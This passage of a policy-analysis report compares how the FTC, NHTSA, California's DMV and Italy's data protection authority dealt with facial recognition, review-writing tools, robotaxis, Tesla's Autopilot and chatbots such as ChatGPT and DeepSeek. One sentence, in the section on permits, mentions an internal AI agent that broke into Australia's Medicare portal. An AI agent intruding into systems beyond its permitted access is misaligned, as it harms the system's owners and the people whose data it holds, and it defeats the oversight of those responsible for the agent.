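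Together, the two rulings let a regulator enforce a broad duty as long as its orders are precise. An order to "make your agents reasonably safe" would probably fail the LabMD court's test, but an order to "block agents from the live internet during testing" would have a much better chance of passing.

### Rite Aid and facial recognition

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. Security staff uploaded pictures, often blurry ones from cameras or phones, to a watchlist. When the software matched a customer to a picture, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

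The system made many mistakes. One picture produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. In another case, staff called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy, and one vendor's contract expressly disclaimed it. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

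No federal rule covered facial recognition in shops, so the FTC relied on its power over unfair practices in its complaint of 19 December 2023. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* describes the case as the agency's first under Section 5 to allege algorithmic bias. The complaint can be checked against each part of the unfairness test.

**Substantial injury.** The FTC alleged that employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers, and stopped some from buying medicine. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Humiliation alone might not have been enough under the 1980 statement, but searches, calls to the police and refused purchases are concrete harms. The FTC also alleged that false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Asian and Latino customers.

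Rite Aid did not tell customers about the cameras and instructed employees not to reveal them, so customers could not reasonably avoid the system.

The FTC had to show that the system's benefits did not outweigh the harm. It asserted this in one sentence, without estimating how much theft the system had prevented. The conclusion is probably right, given how badly the system worked, but a court would have wanted more support for it.

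No court tested these arguments, because Rite Aid settled. The company said it disagreed with the allegations and had used the technology in only "a limited number of stores", according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023). The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used another automated biometric security system, it would have to notify customers it put on a watchlist and, as FTC staff explained, shut the system down if inaccuracy put people at risk.

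Those are strong remedies, but they came very late. Dastin (2020) revealed the programme in a Reuters article, *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores*, on 28 July 2020. If the FTC learned of it then, 1,239 days passed before it proposed an order, which still needed approval from two courts because Rite Aid was bankrupt. According to the FTC, Rite Aid stopped using the system only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. So journalists ended the harm, and the FTC's order later prevented it from resuming. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, well before the ban was due to expire.

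### Rytr and the limits of unfairness

The FTC's next important AI case concerned a tool that other people might misuse. Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, from drafting emails to writing song lyrics. One function drafted customer reviews from a few keywords, and subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details that users had never supplied, and that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews.

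In September 2024 the three Democratic commissioners accused Rytr of unfairness and of giving others the means to deceive. Rytr settled, and in December the FTC finalized an order banning it from offering any service that generates reviews. The ban was to last 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

Both Republican commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, attacked the deception charge. The law has long punished people who supply goods with no honest use, such as falsely labelled clothing, or who know that a buyer will use their product to deceive. But the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any fraud, and Rytr's tool could also help an honest customer write a review. Ferguson argued that the makers of pencils and printers would also be breaking the law under the majority's theory.

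Holyoak (2024) disputed the unfairness charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified a single false review that anyone had posted. She also thought the majority had ignored the benefits. For example, a draft might remind the buyer of a dog shampoo to mention shedding, and other shoppers would gain from the fuller review.

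Holyoak also objected more broadly to making law by settlement. She argued that when the FTC expects no fight in court, it can advance theories that a judge would reject, and other companies change their behaviour anyway for fear of being next. A statement from an earlier FTC case against the car dealer Asbury, quoted in a document on the US government's govinfo site, warns that investigations sometimes last for years and that the mere risk of one can force some businesses to give in. SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from the software industry's trade association, similarly warned of a chilling effect on the whole AI industry.

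The dissenters had the better argument on the evidence. It is hard to imagine an honest reason for one subscriber to generate 10,000 reviews, but the FTC should have found out where some of them went. Still, Holyoak was too strict in demanding proof of harm, since the statute also covers practices "likely to cause" injury, and a regulator that must wait for victims cannot prevent much harm. The remedy was also cruder than necessary, because a limit on the number of reviews per account would have stopped the suspicious users without affecting honest ones.

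On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. By then Ferguson was chairman, and he and Mark Meador were the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopted the dissents. It also relied on President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which the agency was to review its past orders and try to remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr agreed to the withdrawal, so no party argued for keeping the order.

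The next day, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, accused the FTC of putting tech company profits over people and said that Rytr's product had broken the law by enabling unlimited fake reviews (*CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, 2025). Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interpreted the decision as a shift in enforcement from toolmakers to the people who post such reviews. These posters are the more obvious wrongdoers, and since October 2024 a specific rule has let the FTC seek fines from them. But there are many of them and they are hard to find, while the toolmaker is a single company with records of what its users generated. The FTC can still pursue a toolmaker that knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will deceive people.

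### Weak remedies and presidential control

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, only for breaking an existing order or a specific rule. For decades it got money back for consumers by suing in federal court under a section of the Act that mentions only injunctions. Lower courts used that section to order a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that it does not authorize such payments.

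Another section does allow refunds, but unless the company broke a specific rule, the FTC must first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Conduct that causes an unanticipated harm will rarely meet that standard, so a company that causes a new kind of harm can expect little more than an order to stop. This makes the fair-notice problem less serious, since the first offender seldom owes money for guessing wrong, but it also gives companies little reason to look for dangers in advance.

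The FTC can ask a judge for a temporary injunction when a harm is urgent, but its contested cases have taken years. Wyndham came under a binding order in December 2015, more than seven years after the first intrusion and three and a half years after the FTC sued. The order against LabMD came about six and a half years after the investigation began in 2010, and a court later threw it out. Rytr's order came only 82 days after the complaint was published, because the company had already agreed to it.

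The President now has much more control over how the FTC uses its power over unfair practices. Since 1914 the law had allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. The only explanation was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

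A president who dislikes an AI company could now press the FTC to investigate it for unfairness, and replace commissioners who refused. The company could contest an order in court, where the three-part test would still bind the FTC. The law offers much less protection against a president who wants the FTC to leave a company alone. If the FTC drops an order and the company consents, as happened with Rytr, it is hard to see who could appeal.

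## Recall and suspension powers used on self-driving cars

US vehicle law puts more of the work on companies than the FTC Act does. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify the owners and repair the cars for free, even if no official orders it to. The duty also covers software, although Congress had mechanical parts in mind when it passed the law.

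NHTSA also sets detailed standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. When Tesla and others began selling software that steers, no standard covered how well a computer should drive, so NHTSA had to rely on its power over defects.

A recall requires a defect and an unreasonable risk to safety. The Act allows a defect to lie in a vehicle's performance as well as in its parts, but says little else about what a defect is. In 1975 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, set a test in a case about General Motors pickup trucks, whose wheels tended to break when owners overloaded them. The court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, which includes any abuse by owners that the maker could reasonably foresee. Including foreseeable abuse matters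 a great deal for driving software, because its makers usually respond to defect claims by saying that the driver should have been watching the road.

If a manufacturer denies a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, moves on to a deeper engineering analysis and may then ask for a recall. If the company still refuses, NHTSA has to publish an initial decision, hold a public meeting and issue a final order, which the company can challenge in federal court. Companies nearly always agree to a "voluntary" recall before that point.

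### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA can't find a defect in driving software unless it hears about the crashes, and until 2021 it depended largely on complaints and news reports. On 29 June 2021 it served an order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing businesses, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order required them to report serious crashes within a day of learning of them. It covered automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises.

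NHTSA required companies to report certain crashes within one day without writing a rule. Its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) bases the requirement on the agency's power to demand reports from companies. The requirement was due to end in June 2024, but NHTSA amended the order in 2023 and again in 2025, and companies still have to report. An expiry clause is a weak limit on an agency that can extend the deadline by itself.

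In this case, though, the reporting duty was later relaxed. The third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and gives companies five days to report instead of one. They also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed away. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said that manufacturers would "spend less time on unnecessary process" and that the change would still advance safety.

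The extra four days probably do little harm, since none of the inquiries below moved fast enough for them to matter. Losing the towing reports is more worrying. NHTSA built its case against Tesla's Autopilot on hundreds of crashes, most with no recorded injury, and a pattern is harder to spot when companies report only the worst cases. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also found that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them.

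### California suspends Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under state permits. At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching seven miles an hour before it stopped again.

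The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which moving out of traffic would have been sensible. No rule covered what a driverless car should do when a person is trapped beneath it, and the engineers had evidently not prepared for that either.

Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop and that nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked for the rest of the video, which it received on 13 October. Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

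Cruise and General Motors then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise staff planned to play the full 45-second video and answer any questions, so they did not bring up the dragging themselves. But a poor internet connection disrupted several of the meetings, and a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

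What Cruise disclosed depended on whom it was talking to:

- It played the full video for San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, without connection problems, and discussed the dragging with them.
- It gave NHTSA the full video on 3 October, but left the dragging out of the written reports it filed that day and on 11 October. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.
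- It showed journalists a video that stopped just before its car hit the woman, and did not tell them about the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and interviewed no regulators, so its finding that Cruise meant to be open deserves some caution. Even by Cruise's own account, its staff knew the most important fact about the crash and did not say it aloud to the agency that had licensed the car, so the argument over the video matters less than it seems to.

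The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds:

1. The vehicles' performance showed that they were not safe for the public.
2. Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
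3. An act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
4. Safety on public roads required an immediate suspension.

The California DMV acted on evidence from one crash and one meeting. Its order on the testing permit concluded only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. That would be weak support for a finding of defect, but it was enough to suspend a permit. Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop all its driverless cars in the city, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

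The safeguards for Cruise were weak. The suspension had no end date and would last until the company satisfied the department that it had fixed the problems. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but the department's own director or a representative would hear the case, and the suspension would stay in force meanwhile. But the order still let Cruise test its cars with a human safety driver, which gave it a way to collect the evidence it needed.

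Later events mostly supported the DMV. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and, about a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*). In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required the company to report regularly on its software updates and traffic violations for two years. NHTSA could extend those terms by at most one year, and only if it gave Cruise written reasons, which is a better expiry clause than the one in the crash-reporting order.

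Cruise then admitted to the Justice Department that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

### The inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. It keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. NHTSA first investigated it after a Tesla drove under a lorry in Florida in 2016, killing its driver. The agency closed that inquiry without seeking a recall, though it criticised how Tesla marketed the system, according to AgriNews (2023).

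NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 13 August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Its investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, because the data were poor, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was irrelevant. The findings in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) rest on the other 467:

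| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

At least 13 crashes were fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that drivers could have seen the danger for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Tesla could not supply a full count of crashes because it mostly received data from those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police.

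NHTSA argued that driver inattention was foreseeable because Autopilot did so much of the driving that people trusted it, while its checks on their attention were too weak. It did not claim that Autopilot was broken. The appeals court applied much the same reasoning to overloaded pickups in 1975. Tesla replied that the driver operates the car and is responsible for it at all times. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis but would recall the cars "in the interest of resolving" the inquiry.

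NHTSA has the stronger argument. A warning to pay attention is easy to give, and by 2023 plenty of evidence showed that many drivers ignored it. But because Tesla agreed to a recall, no court decided whether a system that works as designed is defective when people misuse it.

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, 851 days after the inquiry began. It covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the country with Autopilot. Tesla sent out a software update, so nobody had to visit a garage. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned the system on, and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 almost 99% of the cars had the update, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

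On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the main inquiry, NHTSA opened a second one into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that NHTSA also tested cars with the camera obscured and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

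Twenty crashes in about four months show that the update did not end the problem, but determining whether it helped would take a comparison of crashes per mile before and after. NHTSA appears not to have announced a conclusion in the two and a half years since. The three fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson reported in November 2026 don't show whether the update helped either, because a report that Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, was switched on does not establish that it caused the crash.

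### Why the permit was faster

California acted faster than NHTSA mainly because the burden of proof was on the company. The state had forbidden driverless cars on public roads without a permit, so when it doubted Cruise's cars, it could withdraw permission and leave Cruise to show that they were safe. Nobody needs federal permission to sell a car with Autopilot, so NHTSA had to show that something was wrong with the system. It spent more than two years collecting evidence from crashes while drivers kept using Autopilot.

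The comparison exaggerates the effect of the permit. Cruise owned its 950 cars and could park them all within hours, while Tesla's customers owned two million. Cruise also had no human driver to blame. NHTSA would probably have needed longer than 22 days to understand Autopilot under any law, but a different law might have let it suspend the system in the meantime.

A permit also covers only the activities that require one. California did not require a permit for Autopilot, because a human supervised it, so the DMV could not have stopped Tesla by suspending a permit, as it did with Cruise. Similarly, if developers needed a licence only when releasing an AI model to the public, it would not have covered the internal agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

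If a regulator quickly suspends a company that did nothing wrong, the company loses its business while it waits for a hearing, and a small developer might not survive the wait. California could have reduced that risk without delaying the suspension, for example by setting an end date for it and sending appeals to someone outside the department.

### Waymo and the inquiries still open

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a similar problem with a remedy. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta did not stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was still crossing. The district's lawyer complained that five of them came after Waymo had written to say that software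 updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district could only ask because Texas did not yet require a permit that officials could have suspended.

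Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December, 54 days after the inquiry opened. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that made cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again too early. Waymo had finished installing new software to fix this on 17 November, so the recall itself did not change how the cars drove. It was useful because Waymo formally told NHTSA that there was a defect and that a particular fix would cure it, claims NHTSA could check.

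Waymo cars continued to commit school bus violations after the fix, including in Austin in January 2026. The NTSB, the federal accident board, is also investigating the Austin violations. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

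Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) noted Waymo's response that it had received no citations since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a ticket. NHTSA's "majority" is also hard to interpret, because the total number of incidents is not public and the cars may have driven many more miles after the fix than before it.

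Waymo has issued other recalls since. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled 4,488 after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo did not have a final fix, so it kept its cars off freeways altogether. The Austin schools had wanted this kind of partial restriction, which costs a company far less than a suspension, but in both recalls Waymo itself chose what to do.

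NHTSA needs very little evidence to start an inquiry. In October 2025 it began examining 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, and 23 people were hurt, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In January 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. That October it took up a petition, supported by links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

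But a company can keep a car on the road while an inquiry is open. Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, after certifying for itself that the car met every federal standard. The same day, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had reached that conclusion and whether it had treated some of the standards as inapplicable, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

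## Italy's urgent orders against chatbots

A European data protection authority can stop a company from using personal data before it finishes investigating, whereas NHTSA has to build a case against a car before it can force a recall. Italy's authority, the Garante Privacy (the Garante), did this to ChatGPT in March 2023. Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, welcomed the order as the first decision of its kind in the world, although ChatGPT was already unavailable in China and Russia.

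A privacy regulator acted first because chatbots use personal data at every stage. Developers train them on web pages about real people, users type in private details, and the answers sometimes contain false claims about someone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all of this, even when the company is foreign. It works much like a general duty because it requires companies to handle data lawfully, openly and accurately, without naming any technology. The EU's AI Act was still a draft at the time. The newspaper Il Foglio (2023) called the order a reminder to the public that Europe already regulated AI through data protection law.

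### The power to stop data processing

Article 58 of the GDPR lets each national authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so banning the processing of their data in practice bans the service. The authority needs grounds to think the company is breaking the GDPR, but it does not have to show that anyone was hurt.

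A company with offices in the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main office, and the other authorities have to work through that one. Under Article 66, however, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can act alone, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. If it wants a lasting measure, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, for an urgent decision.

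Italy also lets the president of the Garante act alone in an emergency, when there is no time to convene its four-member board. The board must confirm the measure at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. Otherwise the measure is void from the day he took it.

In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so it had no lead authority and the Garante did not need to use Article 66. The Garante's order cites only Article 58 and the Italian rule. Article 66's three-month limit on emergency measures therefore did not apply, and the ban could have lasted indefinitely once the board had confirmed it. The limit protects only companies with a recognised base in the EU.

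### ChatGPT in March and April 2023

- **20 March:** A bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante learned of this from the press.
- **30 March:** The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. It gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply.
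- **31 March:** The Garante announced the order, with immediate effect, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI then blocked users in Italy.
- **3 to 7 April:** OpenAI offered to meet, held a video call with the board on 5 April, and asked it to lift the ban.
- **8 April:** The board confirmed the president's order.
- **11 April:** The board set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven.
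- **28 April:** OpenAI reported that it had done so, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

The response took at most ten days, far less than NHTSA's or the FTC's. Garante Privacy (2023) had correspondingly thin evidence, relying on media reports and a check of its own. It found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting data to train its models, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. Children under 13, whom OpenAI's terms excluded, could therefore receive answers unsuitable for their age.

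The leak prompted the investigation but is not among these grounds, and OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The practices the order did cite dated from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so it is not obvious why they had become urgent by 30 March. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian technology mailing list, the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order never explained why the president could not wait for the board. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, also found the reasoning poor and the decision rushed.

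Blengino was right about this, because nobody can check whether an emergency was real if the authority doesn't describe it. The board's confirmation nine days later was only a modest safeguard, because the president is one of its four members. OpenAI could have gone to court within 60 days, but it negotiated instead, and no court seems to have ruled on the ban itself.

The ban was also poorly matched to the Garante's main complaint, which was OpenAI's use of Italians' data in training. Blocking Italian users did not remove that data from the model, and someone in France could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan. The ban was most useful as pressure on OpenAI to change its practices.

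### The conditions for coming back

The Garante's second order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet the first seven conditions:

1. Publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models.
2. Let people in Italy object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
3. Let them have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted.
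4. Show users the notice before they registered.
5. Stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
6. Give users an easy way to object to such training, if it chose legitimate interest.
7. Ask users their age and turn away those who were too young.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and propose a proper age verification system by 31 May.

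This was a better way to end a suspension than California's order against Cruise, which left the company to work out what would satisfy the department. OpenAI knew what to do and did most of it in 17 days. The Garante also accepted imperfect measures. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false information, and offered people a form and an email address. Its age check asked new users for a date of birth, but children could enter a false one.

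The danger of taking a service offline by urgent order is that the company will agree to almost anything to restore it. The media campaign OpenAI agreed to had little to do with an emergency, and the Garante would have found it much harder to obtain by ordinary means. The Garante did, however, let ChatGPT return before the campaign started.

The campaign still led to a dispute. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, and bought space in two papers. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it first, and later refused to let the company use its logo. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists this dispute among the grounds for the fine.

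### What the ban did to Italian programmers

The ban came without warning and applied to one country, which made it a natural experiment. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studies more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after. A change in activity that occurred only in Italy was probably caused by the ban.

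Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how much code Italians produced, but they became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or task) on a given day. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, produced more. Their chance of contributing code on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%, and other programmers accepted more of their proposed changes.

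Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have lost more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they saved with its help, though they acknowledge that it may simply have distracted them. The estimates for quantity are barely statistically significant, but the evidence on accepted changes is stronger. The study covers a few days before Easter, when GitHub Copilot, a rival coding tool, remained available. It also concerns models from early 2023, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a similar ban now.

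An earlier version, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure covered only "releases" (finished versions of software) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their daily chance of making a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 2.4%. Broader measures of their work showed no significant change, and the 2024 paper replaced this version.

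Both versions found that many Italians tried to get round the block. OpenAI refused connections from Italy, but users could still get access through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than the rest of the EU would have predicted, on a relative scale that runs to 100. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week.

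Not everyone who searches for a VPN goes on to use one, and many employers forbid them at work. Still, a national block on a website mostly stops people who won't spend ten minutes getting round it, so it probably won't stop a determined teenager. The block worked much better on OpenAI, which wanted to operate openly in Italy.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

The ordinary procedure took far longer. The Garante notified OpenAI of its formal allegations in January 2024, fined the company €15 million on 2 November and announced the fine on 20 December. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the violations included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users. The Garante also penalised OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023 leak to it and for not checking users' ages, and ordered another information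 campaign, lasting six months.

OpenAI challenged the decision. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide the case, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Ireland's data protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante made its formal allegations. The Garante sent the continuing breaches to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those that had ended by that date. The court disagreed and, following an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, held that a case moves to the new lead authority if the change happens before a final decision, whether or not the breach has ended.

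This rule makes it clear who may investigate a breach, since nobody has to decide first exactly when the breach ended. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, in which case nobody can punish it. A company under investigation in a dozen countries could then escape every pending fine by opening one European office. The critique describes the law as unsettled and suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

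The judgment does not remove the emergency power. The court named Article 66 as an exception to the lead-authority system, though it found that the exception did not apply to this fine. The Garante could therefore still stop ChatGPT in an emergency, but where it cannot impose the final penalty itself, it can now do so only for three months at a time.

### Replika and DeepSeek

ChatGPT was the second of three chatbots that the Garante stopped by urgent order. The first was Replika, an app from the American company Luka that offers users a virtual friend or partner. The third was the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

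| | Replika | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | 2 February 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 |
| Main grounds | Risks to children and emotionally fragile users; no age check | No notice or legal basis for training; inaccuracy; no age check | Inadequate answers about how it used Italians' data |
| Response time | Unclear, as concern grew from press reports and tests | At most 10 days | 2 days after the Garante's first questions |
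| Result | Suspended on conditions in June 2023; €5 million fine in 2025 | Service back after 29 days; fine annulled | Ban still in force in March 2026 |

The cases ended differently largely because the companies responded differently. OpenAI offered to cooperate within four days. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, which left the Garante with nothing to negotiate. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so other companies could still offer the same model.

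A "provisional" order that lasts more than a year is hard to call an emergency measure. DeepSeek could probably have ended it sooner by cooperating, which makes the length less unfair to the company, but its users in Italy had no way to shorten the ban. If the Garante had acted under Article 66, it would have had to seek a European decision after three months or let the ban lapse.

### Privacy, children and emotional harm

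The Replika order is the clearest candidate for mission creep. The Garante was partly concerned that a chatbot designed to affect people's moods could harm children or people in a fragile state. That worry is reasonable, but it would be much the same if the app stored no personal data. The Garante raised a similar concern in the ChatGPT order when it objected to unsuitable answers for children under 13.

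There is a stronger case for handling age checks under privacy law. The GDPR has special rules on when a child can consent to the use of their data, and a company can't follow them if it doesn't know which users are children. In the ChatGPT case, the Garante's allegations in January 2024 included a breach of Article 8, on children's consent, but its final decision based the charge about age checks on Articles 24 and 25, which contain general duties to organise data processing properly. No court has decided whether those duties require age verification, because the Court of Rome decided the case on jurisdiction alone.

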